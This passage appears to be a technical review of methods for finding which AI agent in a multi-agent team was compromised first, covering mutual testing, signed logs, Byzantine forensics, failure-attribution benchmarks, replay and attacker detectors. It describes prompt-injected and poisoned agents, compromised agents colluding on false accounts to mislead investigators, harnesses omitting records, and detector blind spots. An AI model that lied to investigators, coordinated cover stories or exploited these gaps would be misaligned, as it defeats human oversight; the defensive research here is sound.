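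The PMC model assumes that honest tests are never wrong, which is unrealistic for AI agents. Suppose two of five agents are compromised, and each clean agent recognises a compromised agent with probability 0.8, independently of the others. All three clean agents then accuse a given compromised agent only 51% of the time, so the rule of counting accusations often fails. Agents that use the same language model may also miss the same signs of compromise.

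Mutual testing can also come too late. In most of the frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, a planted error spread to every agent, which left none to report honestly. Even when mutual testing works, it shows only which agents are compromised at the time of the test, and the investigator still has to infer the source from that.

### When agents can test only their neighbours

Identifying every compromised agent in a large network takes many tests. If up to 400 of 1,000 agents may be compromised, each agent needs at least 400 testers, for a total of at least 400,000 tests. Alon, Mossel and Pemantle (2015) show in *Corruption Detection on Networks* that far fewer tests are enough to classify all but a small fraction $\delta$ of agents correctly, provided that clean agents are in the majority and the network is well connected. The number of tests per agent depends on $\delta$ but not on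 the size of the network.

"Well connected" here means the network is an expander. In an expander, every small set of agents has more neighbours outside the set than it has members, and any two large sets have at least one link between them. Random networks have this property when every agent has the same, sufficiently large number of links.

The method starts by joining any two neighbours that vouch for each other. Each connected group is either entirely clean or entirely compromised, because a clean agent never vouches for a compromised one. In an expander, nearly all the clean agents end up in one group. If clean agents outnumber compromised ones by a large enough margin, this group contains more than half the network, so it must be clean. The investigator can then trust what its members report about their neighbours, which shows whether almost all the other agents are clean or compromised.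 If clean agents have only a bare majority, identification is still possible in principle, but the time the method takes can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

An investigation can fail in a poorly connected network even when almost every agent is honest. Suppose an orchestrator has ten outer agents, which can test only the orchestrator. If the orchestrator and one outer agent are compromised, the nine honest outer agents accuse the orchestrator, and the compromised one joins them to look honest. Only the orchestrator tests the outer agents, and its reports can't be trusted, so any outer agent could be the second liar. The investigator therefore can't be certain that any particular agent is clean, although nine of the eleven are.

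Alon and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks that would break into small pieces if a small fraction of agents were removed. This includes any large network that can be drawn on paper without crossing links. The result concerns certainty, though, and with an even prior, each outer agent in the example is still 90% likely to be clean. A few extra tests would solve the problem. If the outer agents formed a ring and each also tested its two neighbors, the investigator could always identify up to two compromised agents.

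### Asking who passed it on

An investigator who already has a snapshot can ask the compromised agents how the compromise reached them. In *Rumor Source Detection under Querying with Untruthful Answers*, Choi, Moon and colleagues (2017) consider two questions: "Are you the source?" and "Who told you?" They assume that the rumour spread on a regular tree under the SI model, and that each answer is truthful with a fixed probability, independently of the others.

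In one method, the investigator asks every node near the rumor center several times whether it is the source, keeps the nodes that mostly say yes, and picks the most central of them. In the other, the investigator also asks who told the node. This search starts at the rumor center, where the investigator asks several times, moves to the neighbour named most often, and repeats the process until reaching the source. Choi and colleagues calculate how many questions are enough for 95% accuracy on a tree with three links per node.

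| Method | Assumption about answers | Sufficient number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ask many nodes whether they are the source | 70% truthful | 6,156 |
| Follow the answers about who told them | 60% truthful about who told them, always truthful about being the source | 166 |

The comparison favours the second method because it assumes that nodes never lie about being the source. *Information Source Finding in Networks* (Choi, Moon and colleagues, 2020) allows nodes to lie both about whether they are the source and about who told them, and each of its methods asks both questions. On a Facebook network, where 60% of answers about being the source and 30% of answers about who told them were truthful, choosing each node based on earlier answers took about 600 queries to exceed 90% accuracy, while choosing all the nodes in advance took more than 4,000.

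These results depend on lies being independent. If an agent answers a yes-or-no question truthfully 60% of the time, the majority of 25 independent answers is right about 85% of the time. If the agent decides once whether to lie and sticks to its story, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however often the investigator asks. Compromised agents can also agree on a story. If C compromised B and D, all three could name B as the source, and their consistent answers would lead the investigator to the wrong agent. An agent may also give a false answer without lying, for example because an operator has cleared the conversation in which it received the instruction.

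### Making lies provable

Engineers try to keep evidence that a lying agent can't change, so that its false answers contradict the evidence. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if the data changes. In a hash chain, each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link.

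*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) combines these tools in a system for networks of computers. Each node logs every message it sends or receives. The sender attaches a signed fingerprint of its log to each message, and the recipient sends back a signed fingerprint of its own log with its acknowledgement. If either node later deletes the exchange from its log, the other can prove it with the fingerprint it received.

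A node might keep two logs and show a different one to each partner. Suppose node B has 10 units of storage to lend and grants 8 to A and 5 to C. Neither A nor C can detect the problem alone. To catch this, each node has a set of witnesses, which collect the signed fingerprints that others received from it and require a single log that matches them all. The witnesses then rerun the log on a correct copy of the node's software and compare the results.

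One honest witness per node is enough because it holds evidence that anyone can check, whereas mutual testing needs an honest majority. By Haeberlen and colleagues' formula, in a network of 100 nodes where 30% are faulty, assigning eight random witnesses to each node keeps the chance that some node has only faulty witnesses below 1%.

PeerReview distinguishes between exposing a node, which requires proof, and suspecting it. It only suspects a node that never answers, because the node's messages may be delayed. Some faults leave no proof. A weather station can report a gale on a calm day, and its log will contain only the reading it reported. Two faulty nodes can also conceal messages they exchanged. If a fault affects an honest node, PeerReview guarantees only that the honest nodes will eventually expose or permanently suspect some faulty node that helped pass on the fault's effects. That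 node could be a relay, in which case the source may still be unidentified.

Applying PeerReview to AI agents raises two further problems. Rerunning a log works only if the same inputs always produce the same outputs, but language models usually choose words partly at random. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed auditing system for groups of agents, cites earlier work, CSAR, which solved this for ordinary software by also logging the random choices. For a language model, the log would also have to identify the exact model version.

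The second problem is harder because PeerReview looks for nodes that depart from their software, and an agent that obeys a malicious message may be running exactly the software it should. A rerun with the same message would produce the same harmful action, and the witness would find no fault. The investigator can still follow the signed messages back from the harmful action, but the cryptography can't show which messages were malicious, so somebody has to judge that.

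### How many culprits signed votes can name

Signatures can resolve a case of two against two if the liars contradict themselves. Suppose A, B, C and D vote on whether to publish a piece of software, and any three matching votes make a decision. C and D are compromised. They send A signed votes to approve it, then send B signed votes to reject it. A has three votes for approval and B has three for rejection. When A and B compare these votes, they find that C and D each signed both, which proves that C and D broke the rules.

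A Byzantine agreement protocol lets a group reach the same decision even if some members behave arbitrarily. Many such protocols use $3t+1$ members to tolerate up to $t$ faulty ones, and require $2t+1$ votes for a decision. If more than $t$ members are faulty, the group can reach two conflicting decisions. At least $2(2t+1)-(3t+1) = t+1$ members must then have voted for both.

Honest members can sometimes change their votes in a later round, so conflicting votes from different rounds don't prove misconduct by themselves. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *BFT Protocol Forensics*, show that what an investigator can prove then depends on small details of the protocol. In the protocols they analysed with $3t+1$ members, the number of provable culprits is usually either $t+1$ or zero. With one version of PBFT, a widely used protocol, the records of a single honest member are enough to identify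 $t+1$ culprits, provided no more than $2t$ members are faulty. With another version, an investigator can't prove anyone's guilt even with the records of every honest member.

The second version replaces some signatures with codes based on a secret that the sender and recipient share. These codes convince the recipient, but they prove nothing to a third party because the recipient could have created them too. Sheng and colleagues also studied protocols that tolerate $t$ faulty members out of only $2t+1$ by assuming that messages arrive on time. In those protocols, an investigator can never prove more than one member guilty.

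These proofs show which agents broke the voting rules, but not which of them was compromised first. They also don't help if a compromised agent persuades clean agents to vote for the same harmful decision, because no agent then signs conflicting votes.

A signature shows that somebody used a particular key, but not why. If a poisoned web page compromises B, the malicious messages that B sends to C carry B's genuine signature. If an attacker steals B's key, the attacker's messages carry it too. Like the hidden marks in generated text discussed earlier, a signature links words to an agent without showing where the agent got them.

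### Intact records can still be incomplete

An AI agent's harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its tool calls, usually writes the agent's record. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. They added a hash chain to one harness, then made the harness leave a model reply out of the record in 14 runs and add an invented sentence in another 14. The chain verified as intact all 28 times, because it only shows whether a record has changed since the harness wrote it.

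Records can be wrong without any attack. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, rejected some of the model's replies without recording the replies or the rejections. This left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one model, and the records showed no sign of them. Like the undetected agents and missing links discussed earlier, such gaps can make a relay look like the source. The July 2026 OpenAI incident, described in a later section, also involved altered transcripts.

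Checking records against a separate log detects alterations much better than reading the records carefully. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, one language model flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the originals. Panels of three people flagged 37% and 10%. The researchers also logged what passed between the harness and the model from outside the harness. Comparing this log with the records caught 64 of 66 alterations in a new set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

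Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that a second writer besides the agent is necessary. If an agent sends a forbidden email and leaves it out of its signed log, the log is the same as if it had never sent the email, so no check of that log can show that the agent obeyed the rules. A mail server outside the agent's control could reveal the email, but if a person and the agent share an account, the server's log may not show which of them sent it.

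*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) stores fingerprints of an agent's log on a blockchain. It guarantees that nobody can change recorded events unnoticed, but acknowledges that some events may not reach the recorder.

### Identity and logging standards in 2026

Signatures and logs help an investigation across several companies only if the companies identify agents and record events in compatible ways. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began a programme to address this on February 17, 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes plans to support industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. NIST's guidelines will be voluntary.

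The technical work is at an early stage. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents could log their actions in a tamper-proof way and link those actions to a person's authorisation. They propose building on existing standards, such as OAuth, which lets software act with limited permissions, and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. The project will at first cover agents inside organisations and exclude external agents from untrusted sources, so it won't yet help trace a compromise that such an agent brought in. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the outline of a November 10 talk on NIST's next steps, Galluzzo (2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

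Zhao reports that, as of September 2026, an international standard on logging for AI systems had reached its final draft and a European one was awaiting approval. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. The Act doesn't specify which records would settle a dispute about what an agent did.

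A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, comes closer to what an investigator needs. It requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields include only the action an agent requested, without details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could show that B sent a message but not that C received it, so it would lack the link needed to trace the compromise from C back to B. Zhao recommends adding these details and having a second, independent system record every important type of action.

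## How accurately do current methods name the responsible agent?

Two lines of research have produced tools that analyze the record of a team of AI agents and name the one responsible. Failure attribution tools are meant to find the agent whose mistake made a task fail, which may not be the agent where a compromise began. Attacker detection tools are meant to find the agents that an attacker controls directly, which is closer to finding the source, but test results rarely include how often these tools name the right agent.

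A method built for one kind of problem can do badly on another. In *Who Broke the System?*, Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026) took two methods designed to trace planted documents and applied them to ordinary task failures. Both named the responsible agent less than 34% of the time, compared with 69% for a method built for such failures. Xia and colleagues argue that this is because attacks tend to leave recognisable traces, while ordinary failures build up from small missteps.

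### Naming the agent behind a failed task

The best-known test of failure attribution is Who&When, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2025 along with their definition of the decisive error. It contains logs of 184 failures from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, each for a particular question, and the other is Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours marking the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure and writing down their reasons. They were unsure about 15–30% of their own annotations and discussed those cases until they agreed.

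Zhang and colleagues then gave the same task to language models in three ways. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step and stopped at the first mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. On the longer Magentic-One logs, no method found the step more than 9% of the time.

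Newer methods do much better on the same test. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) works backwards from the final answer, following hand-offs between agents and distinctive numbers or phrases that recur in earlier steps. A language model then receives detailed records of the linked steps and a brief outline of the rest. AgentLocate (Xia and colleagues) has a model propose an agent and a step, has three differently prompted copies review the proposal, and fine-tunes the model on the results.

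*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, August 2026) provides a harder test, with 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 steps, compared with 22 steps in Who&When. It also proposes a method, RCTA, which picks out suspicious steps and checks whether the error was already in the instructions the agent received.

| Test | Method and model | Correct answer supplied? | Agent or role | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
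| Who&When | Best results in 2025 | Average of both | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Whole log at once, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 65.8% | 28.3% |
| Who&When | CoLFA, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| Who&When | CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | Yes | 66.3% | 46.7% |
| Who&When, algorithm-built teams only | AgentLocate, Qwen-7B | No | 69.0% | 38.1% |
| LongRCA Bench | RCTA, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | No | 51.1% | 24.1% |
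| LongRCA Bench | CoLFA, GLM-5.3-Flash | No | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Much of the progress on Who&When comes from better models and prompts. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash found 17% of the decisive steps when it read the whole log at once. It found 37% when Luo and colleagues gave it CoLFA's prompt and the full text of every agent's steps. Selecting and condensing the steps raised this to 45%.

The percentages AgentLocate reports are all multiples of 1/42, which suggests it was tested on only 42 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval around 69% runs from about 54% to 81%.

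In the LongRCA result for roles, RCTA also beats a simple baseline by only about 11 percentage points. The runs come from five data sets, and always naming the role most often responsible in each one would be right 40.3% of the time.

Long logs are hard partly because each additional step is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose a method stops at the first step it suspects, and 100 harmless steps precede the decisive error. If the method has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless step, independently of the others, it will stop too early in $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%, of runs. In LongRCA Bench, the step-by-step method found the exact step only 5% of the time. An investigator looking for the earliest malicious message has the same problem, even with a complete log.

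Another common mistake is to blame the agent where an error becomes visible. Xia and colleagues found that several methods often wrongly blamed agents that check or retrieve information late in a run. These agents are often the real culprits, but errors made earlier also often surface there first, just as a compromise may surface at a relay.

LongRCA's rules are meant to distinguish the agent that introduced an error from the agents that inherited it. In one travel-planning run, an agent recorded nightly lodging prices as totals for two nights. A later check corrected a different sum but not the lodging total. The annotators assigned the failure to the agent that first recorded the prices, because the later agents had only inherited its error.

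### Whether experts agree on one cause

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) questions whether a failure has one correct cause. Three experts independently examined every step in 289 logs and marked those that contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked only 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and just one marked 56.1%. Experts can disagree because they have different ideas of how the agents should have worked. For example, one might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

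According to In and colleagues, language models seemed bad at failure attribution largely because earlier tests accepted only one answer. The researchers ran each model three times and compared its ranking of suspicious steps with the experts' ranking, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives the most weight to steps the experts agreed on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on the short logs and 0.44 on the long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings.

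The 56.1% figure probably overstates disagreement about the main cause. Experts could mark any number of steps, so an expert who listed a minor mistake added a step that nobody else had marked. In LongRCA Bench, each annotator chose one role and one step. Pairs agreed on the role 66.1% of the time and on the exact step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart.

A definition can pick out one decisive error even when a run contains several mistakes. Who&When does this by counting only the earliest decisive mistake. But trained people who apply such a definition independently often choose different steps. The LongRCA reviewers settled most disagreements by going back to the logs, and excluded 60 of 1,200 runs because the label was ambiguous, invalid or poorly supported. A method's score therefore partly measures how well it agrees with the final reviewers' judgement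 calls.

The source of a compromise is less open to this kind of disagreement because it depends on which agent was compromised first, not on which strategy the team should have followed. People still have to agree on what counts as compromised.

### Changing a step and running it again

Most of the methods above try to judge from a log whether the task would have succeeded if one step had been different. Replay methods test this by changing the step, running the agents again from that point and comparing the outcomes.

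*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-support agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful act, but the agent decided to do it one step earlier. To find the decision step, the method goes back to each step in turn, keeps everything before it, lets the same model choose again, and runs many continuations to the end.

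An early step can seem important only because rerunning from it also reruns every later step, any of which may go differently. Shah therefore selects the last step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome. This is useful for preventing harm, but the selected step can come after the compromise began. If agent B compromises agent C and C compromises agent D, the last chance to stop D's harmful action may be D's own decision, even though the compromise began at B.

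Replay can also give a confusing answer when either of two agents' actions would have been enough to cause the failure. Suppose B uploads the team's access keys to a public folder, and C later uploads them too. The table compares this with a leak that needs both agents, such as one where each publishes half of a key.

| Change | Either upload is enough | Both uploads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove B's upload | Keys still leak | No leak |
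| Remove C's upload | Keys still leak | No leak |
| Remove both | No leak | No leak |
| Share of responsibility (Shapley value) | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

When either upload is enough to cause the leak, removing one at a time suggests that neither agent mattered. The Shapley value avoids this by adding the harmful actions one at a time, in every possible order, and crediting the agent whose action changes the outcome. B gets the credit in the orders where its upload comes first and C gets it in the rest, so each averages one half. But each also gets one half when both uploads are needed, so the result doesn't show whether stopping one agent would have prevented the leak. Shah tested the method on a simulated failure that needed two steps, and it gave the steps 0.44 and 0.45, close to the exact value of 0.455 each.

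Letting later agents choose again changes which agent is held responsible. Suppose B and C would each upload the keys 30% of the time if they could decide again. Rerunning from B's upload gives both agents a new choice, so the keys leak in $1 - 0.7^2$, or 51%, of reruns. Rerunning from C's upload leaves B's upload in place, so the keys always leak. This test therefore identifies B as responsible only because B acted first. The Who&When definition has the same effect because it allows later actions to be corrected along with the mistake being tested.

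None of these tests shows whether B compromised C. To find out, the investigator would have to remove the malicious instruction from B and its messages, then run the team again. If C then behaves normally, its compromise probably depended on B. If C still uploads the keys, it may have received the instruction some other way.

### Why a replay must match the original run

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that before claiming that part of an agent's history caused its behaviour, researchers should restore the agent and its environment to a point during the run, change only that part, and continue the run. Alternatively, researchers could use a method validated against such tests. Either approach would replace the practice of inferring causes from finished logs alone.

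A log can make an entry point look especially dangerous simply because most attacks used it. In one example, a benchmark of attacks on agents, 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived through responses from online services, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks delivered their attacks that way. After adjusting for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed to cause, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data don't show that one route was more effective than the other.

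Comparing actual runs can show how far earlier errors carry over. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs. The agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each fix from a correct copy of the code, but only 36.5% when they inherited the code left by earlier fixes. The inherited code accounted for 48% of the later failures.

Restoring a run exactly can be hard. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states from runs in which tools failed at random, and then restored them. The restored copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved files had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched the original.

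This test used a fixed script instead of a language model, and the final outcome was the same in every case. It shows that copies can match one another without matching the original run, but it doesn't show how often this leads to blaming the wrong agent. Several earlier methods rerun agents from the middle of a task, but according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, none reports measuring how closely the restored run matches the original.

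Investigators face further problems outside the laboratory. Language models on shared servers can respond differently to the same input, so an investigator needs many reruns. Shah's demonstrations also use simulated tools, and replaying a real incident with real tools could send emails or delete files a second time.

Replay can also produce test cases with a known cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also describe Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 labelled cases that researchers made by replaying the beginning of a run and then inserting one error. Experts didn't have to judge which mistake was decisive, but inserted errors may be easier or harder to recognise than natural ones.

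### Separating attackers from the agents they convert

Many security tools classify agents only as harmless or malicious, which puts sources and relays in the same group. *INFA-GUARD* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) separates attack agents, whose instructions, memory or tools the attacker has altered, from infected agents. The attacker did not alter infected agents, but they gave acceptable answers at first and harmful or wrong ones after talking to other agents.

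INFA-Guard turns each agent's messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. It uses the agent's latest reply, the change from its reply in the previous round, and the average of its replies so far. A graph neural network combines these with information from neighbouring agents and gives each agent one score for being an attacker and another for being infected.

INFA-Guard also relies on the fact that every infection has a source. If an agent seems infected but has no suspicious neighbours, the method checks how far the agent is from a known attacker and whether its infection score is rising. If the agent is more than two links away and its score is barely rising, the method treats the case as a false alarm. Otherwise, it labels the most suspicious neighbour as an attacker or as infected. This can find a source that the first scores missed, but it can also mislabel an innocent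 neighbour if the infection came through a shared file that isn't on the map.

PropGuard, by Yan and colleagues, works in more detail, examining the state of each agent in each round. A quick scoring model picks the three most suspicious states, and a small language model searches outwards from them through the record. Another model then classifies which states are harmful and labels the main source of the harm as a message, a tool, the agent's memory or the agent itself. If the source is a message, the investigator turns to another agent, while a tool or memory may contain the entry point.

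Yan and colleagues report that across the main tests, PropGuard's lists of suspected sources included most of the true ones and stayed fairly short. In one case study, an attacker had poisoned the memories of some agents in a team. The three most suspicious states all belonged to honest agents that the poisoned agents had influenced. The search still found every poisoned agent, but it also wrongly named one honest agent.

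Both papers mainly measure how many agents still behave harmfully after the defence has acted. These are the results after three rounds in randomly connected teams using GPT-4o-mini:

| Type of attack | INFA-Guard paper: no defence | INFA-Guard paper: INFA-Guard | PropGuard paper: no defence | PropGuard paper: INFA-Guard | PropGuard paper: PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious prompts (general-knowledge questions) | 59.3% | 23.3% | 44.7% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
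| Malicious tool outputs | 67.5% | 2.1% | 48.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
| Poisoned memory | 38.3% | 6.1% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

Both defences greatly reduce the harm, but the results depend heavily on details of the test set-up. Under tool attacks, INFA-Guard left eight times as many agents misbehaving in the PropGuard tests as in its own tests.

These figures are also weak evidence that a defence has identified the source. INFA-Guard replaces attackers and rewrites the replies of infected agents, so it can reduce harm even if it confuses the two. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often it names the attackers correctly. Their tests suggest that removing the wrong agents can make results worse. AgentXposed, an earlier defence, questions suspicious agents and can expel them. On mathematics problems, the share of agents giving wrong or harmful answers was 18.0% without a defence and 35.7% when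 AgentXposed expelled agents.

Another approach examines activations, the numbers that a language model computes internally as it processes text. Developers record them while the model reads clean and malicious text, then train a simple classifier to tell the two apart. They can also compare activations before and after an agent reads a document to check whether the agent has switched tasks. Such a detector might catch a compromise before the agent does anything harmful, but it requires access to the activations, which customers of closed models don't have.

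An activation detector alone can't distinguish the source from a relay, since both have taken in the same instruction. It would be more useful if it ran after every message and recorded when each agent changed, because it would then act as a monitor and the methods that use arrival times would apply.

### When the first agent flagged is not the source

An agent compromised late can trigger the first alarm if it reacts more strongly than the others. Shefin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* for agents that learn to cooperate by trial and error, such as units in a video game. They call the first agent to fail Patient-0.

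The first stage of their method looks for agents whose decisions have become unstable. Let $J_i(o_i)$ be a cost that is low when agent $i$ strongly favours its current action, given what it observes, $o_i$. The method makes a small change $\eta$ to the observation and calculates

$$L_i = J_i(o_i+\eta) - J_i(o_i) - \nabla J_i(o_i)^{T}\eta.$$

The last term is the change expected if the cost varied linearly. A large remainder means a slight difference in the agent's input could abruptly change its behaviour. The first agent whose remainder goes well outside its normal range is the initial suspect.

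The second stage checks whether another agent pushed the suspect into this state. It uses the critic, a network that estimates how well an agent will do given the actions of the whole team. For agents $j$ and $i$, let $g$ be the rate at which $i$'s expected cost changes with $j$'s action, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives. If

$$g^{T}Hg > 0,$$

then a small deviation by $j$ has a growing effect on $i$. The method adds up $j$'s unusual behaviour over the recent moments when this was true, giving more weight to the latest ones. It then moves from the suspect to the agent with the largest total, and repeats the process until nobody further upstream has a substantial influence.

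Across 500 runs of a simple coordination game with three or five agents and 100 runs of StarCraft II, the method identified Patient-0 in 88.2–99.4% of cases, depending on the set-up. A random guess would be right 33% of the time with three agents and 20% with five. Shefin and colleagues assume that every failure begins at one agent. Teams of language-model agents usually have no critic trained on their joint behaviour, so the calculation doesn't transfer directly to them. An investigator could still apply the same principle by starting from the first alarm and checking which earlier messages could have set it off.

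### From test scores to finding a source

Nearly all these methods receive a complete log, so the remaining difficulty is to recognise which messages are malicious and which agents acted on them. The limits that topology places on source detection, such as 25% for a large tree, apply when the order of events is missing, so they don't cap the accuracy of a tool with full logs. A tool that scores 70% with full logs may be less accurate when given only a snapshot, which doesn't record that order.

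The tests of attacker detection also make the source unusually easy to identify. In a PropGuard example with eight agents, the five honest ones answered a question correctly on their own in the first round, while the three attackers were already arguing for a wrong answer. An agent that gives a harmful answer before reading any other agent's messages can't have got it from another agent. But an attacker could behave well at first and turn harmful later, and in the log it would then look like one of the agents that INFA-Guard calls infected.

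Testing a detector on small teams with several attackers makes it look more reliable than it would be in a large network. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attackers and wrongly flags 5% of other agents. In a team of eight with three attackers, 92% of the agents it flags will be attackers, on average. In a network of 50 with one attacker, only 28% will be. Zhou and colleagues ran INFA-Guard on larger teams without retraining it. After three rounds, it reduced the share of misbehaving agents from 20.9% to 9.1% in teams of 20 and from 17.3% to 9.2% in teams of 50. They don't report how many honest agents it accused.

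Finally, both defences learned from simulated attacks and were tested on the same broad kinds of attack, with prompts that did not adapt to the detector. Yan and colleagues trained PropGuard's search model only on randomly connected teams and then tested it on chains, trees and stars, which is good evidence that it can handle unfamiliar networks. The tests did not cover an attacker who knows how the detector works and could reword the instruction, delay it or let an honest agent deliver it.

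## What if there were several origins, or none in the network?

Ranking suspects always puts some agent first. If B, C and D had each gone wrong separately, or had all read the same poisoned page, the engineer's calculation would still rank C as the most likely source, with the same 50% probability. An investigator therefore has to ask whether the compromise spread between agents and, if it did, how many agents it started from.

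### Spread or coincidence

In *Distinguishing Infections on Different Graph Topologies* (2013), Milling, Caramanis and colleagues test whether a compromise started at one node and spread under the SI model, or whether nodes became compromised independently, as if each had a single link to something outside the network. The test uses a map of the network and a snapshot that may omit most of the compromised nodes. Independent compromise also fits agents that all read the same web page.

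The test measures how tightly the reported nodes cluster. It finds the smallest ball that contains them all, where a ball is the set of nodes within a given number of links of some centre. If the ball's radius is below a threshold, the test classifies the compromise as having spread.

This works when a compromise travels at a limited speed, so that a young outbreak fits in a small ball, and when randomly chosen nodes are usually far apart. For example, in a 100-by-100 grid of agents with opposite edges joined, an outbreak that has travelled at most 15 links in any direction fits in a ball of radius 15. If ten agents were compromised independently, the chance that they would all fit in some ball of radius 25 is below 1%, according to the paper's formula. A threshold radius of 20 would therefore separate the two explanations well.

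Milling and colleagues find that on large grids the error rate tends to zero even when a fixed share of the nodes is compromised and only about $\log n$ of them report it. On trees, the size of the smallest tree connecting the reported nodes is a better measure than the ball because it works for larger outbreaks. In dense random networks, the investigator must look much earlier. No test works once almost every node is compromised or when almost none of the compromised nodes report.

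Teams of AI agents are often small or densely connected, which leaves little clustering to detect. The table below compares the probability of a snapshot under the two explanations, assuming a fixed number of compromised agents and that every possible source is equally likely.

| Network | Compromised agents | Probability under spread divided by probability under independent infection |
|---|---|---|
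| Two-way chain of 100 | Five in a row, away from the ends | about 750,000 |
| Row of five | B, C and D | 2 |
| Orchestrator with ten outer agents | The orchestrator and four others | 2.2 |
| Fully connected group | Any | 1 |

In the hub, the only useful clue is whether the orchestrator is compromised. It is always compromised after a spread, but would be compromised only 45% of the time if five of the eleven agents went wrong independently. In the fully connected group, both explanations make every set of agents equally likely, so the snapshot can't distinguish between them.

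Suppose the engineer initially thinks spread and coincidence are equally likely. Finding B, C and D compromised raises the probability of spread to 67%. The probability that C is the single source is then 33%, not 50%.

Infected agents can also cluster without infecting one another. If somebody poisons a document that B, C and D all work on, the three will be neighbours in the snapshot, and the test will wrongly indicate spread because it assumes that infections from outside strike at random.

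Another test in the same paper may help by comparing two maps of the same nodes. For each map, it divides the radius of the smallest ball by the largest distance between any two nodes. The map with the smaller ratio is the more likely route. An investigator could compare a map of messages with a map of shared files. However, the proof requires a node's neighbours on one map to be unrelated to its neighbours on the other, and agents that write to each other often read the same files.

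### Evidence of spread with many origins

A compromise that spread through the network may still have had several sources. *Localized epidemic detection in networks with overwhelming noise* (Meirom, Milling and colleagues, 2014) describes a test meant to work with many starting points. It counts hotspots, which are reported nodes whose $K$ nearest neighbours are all reported too. If nodes report independently with probability $p$, a reported node is a hotspot with probability $p^K$. With 10% of nodes reporting and $K=2$, about 10 in 1,000 reported nodes would be hotspots by chance. A much larger count indicates spread, because each origin infects the nodes around it.

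The researchers simulated outbreaks on a network of 33,696 nodes built from Enron employees' emails. About 6% of nodes were infected, but only about 100 of those reported it, and there were also about 800 false reports. The error rate was low and barely changed as the number of starting points rose to 200.

Meirom and colleagues were unsure whether the earlier tests could handle so many starting points. *Infection Analysis on Irregular Networks through Graph Signal Processing* (2018) states that those tests fail when an epidemic has several origins. Distant origins produce widely separated clusters that no small ball can contain, so a test based on the ball may misclassify several outbreaks as coincidence.

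### Counting the origins

A method that assumes a single source can be badly wrong when there are two. Suppose a compromise starts at agents 30 and 70 on a long chain and spreads about 20 places in each direction, so that agents 10 to 90 are compromised. The usual best guess for the source is the middle agent, 50, but the two outbreaks met there, so it was one of the last to be compromised.

If the investigator knows there were two origins, they can calculate likelihoods as before, but for pairs of suspects. The next table gives the results for five compromised agents in the interior of a long chain, assuming that both origins started at the same time and that all pairs were equally likely beforehand.

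| Position | Chance of being the origin if there was one | Chance of being an origin if there were two |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6% | 29% |
| Second | 25% | 47.5% |
| Third | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| Fourth | 25% | 47.5% |
| Fifth | 6% | 29% |

The most likely pair, the second and fourth agents, has a probability of only 17.5% and leaves out the best single suspect. The number of combinations also grows quickly with the number of origins. With 100 compromised agents, there are 100 single suspects, 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

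Likelihood alone can't determine the number of origins. For the five agents on the chain, the best explanation with one origin gives the snapshot a probability of 37.5%. The best with two gives 44%, and the best with three or four gives 50%. If all five agents were origins, the probability would be 100%, because nothing would have had to spread. Maximizing likelihood would therefore always lead to the answer that every compromised agent was an origin.

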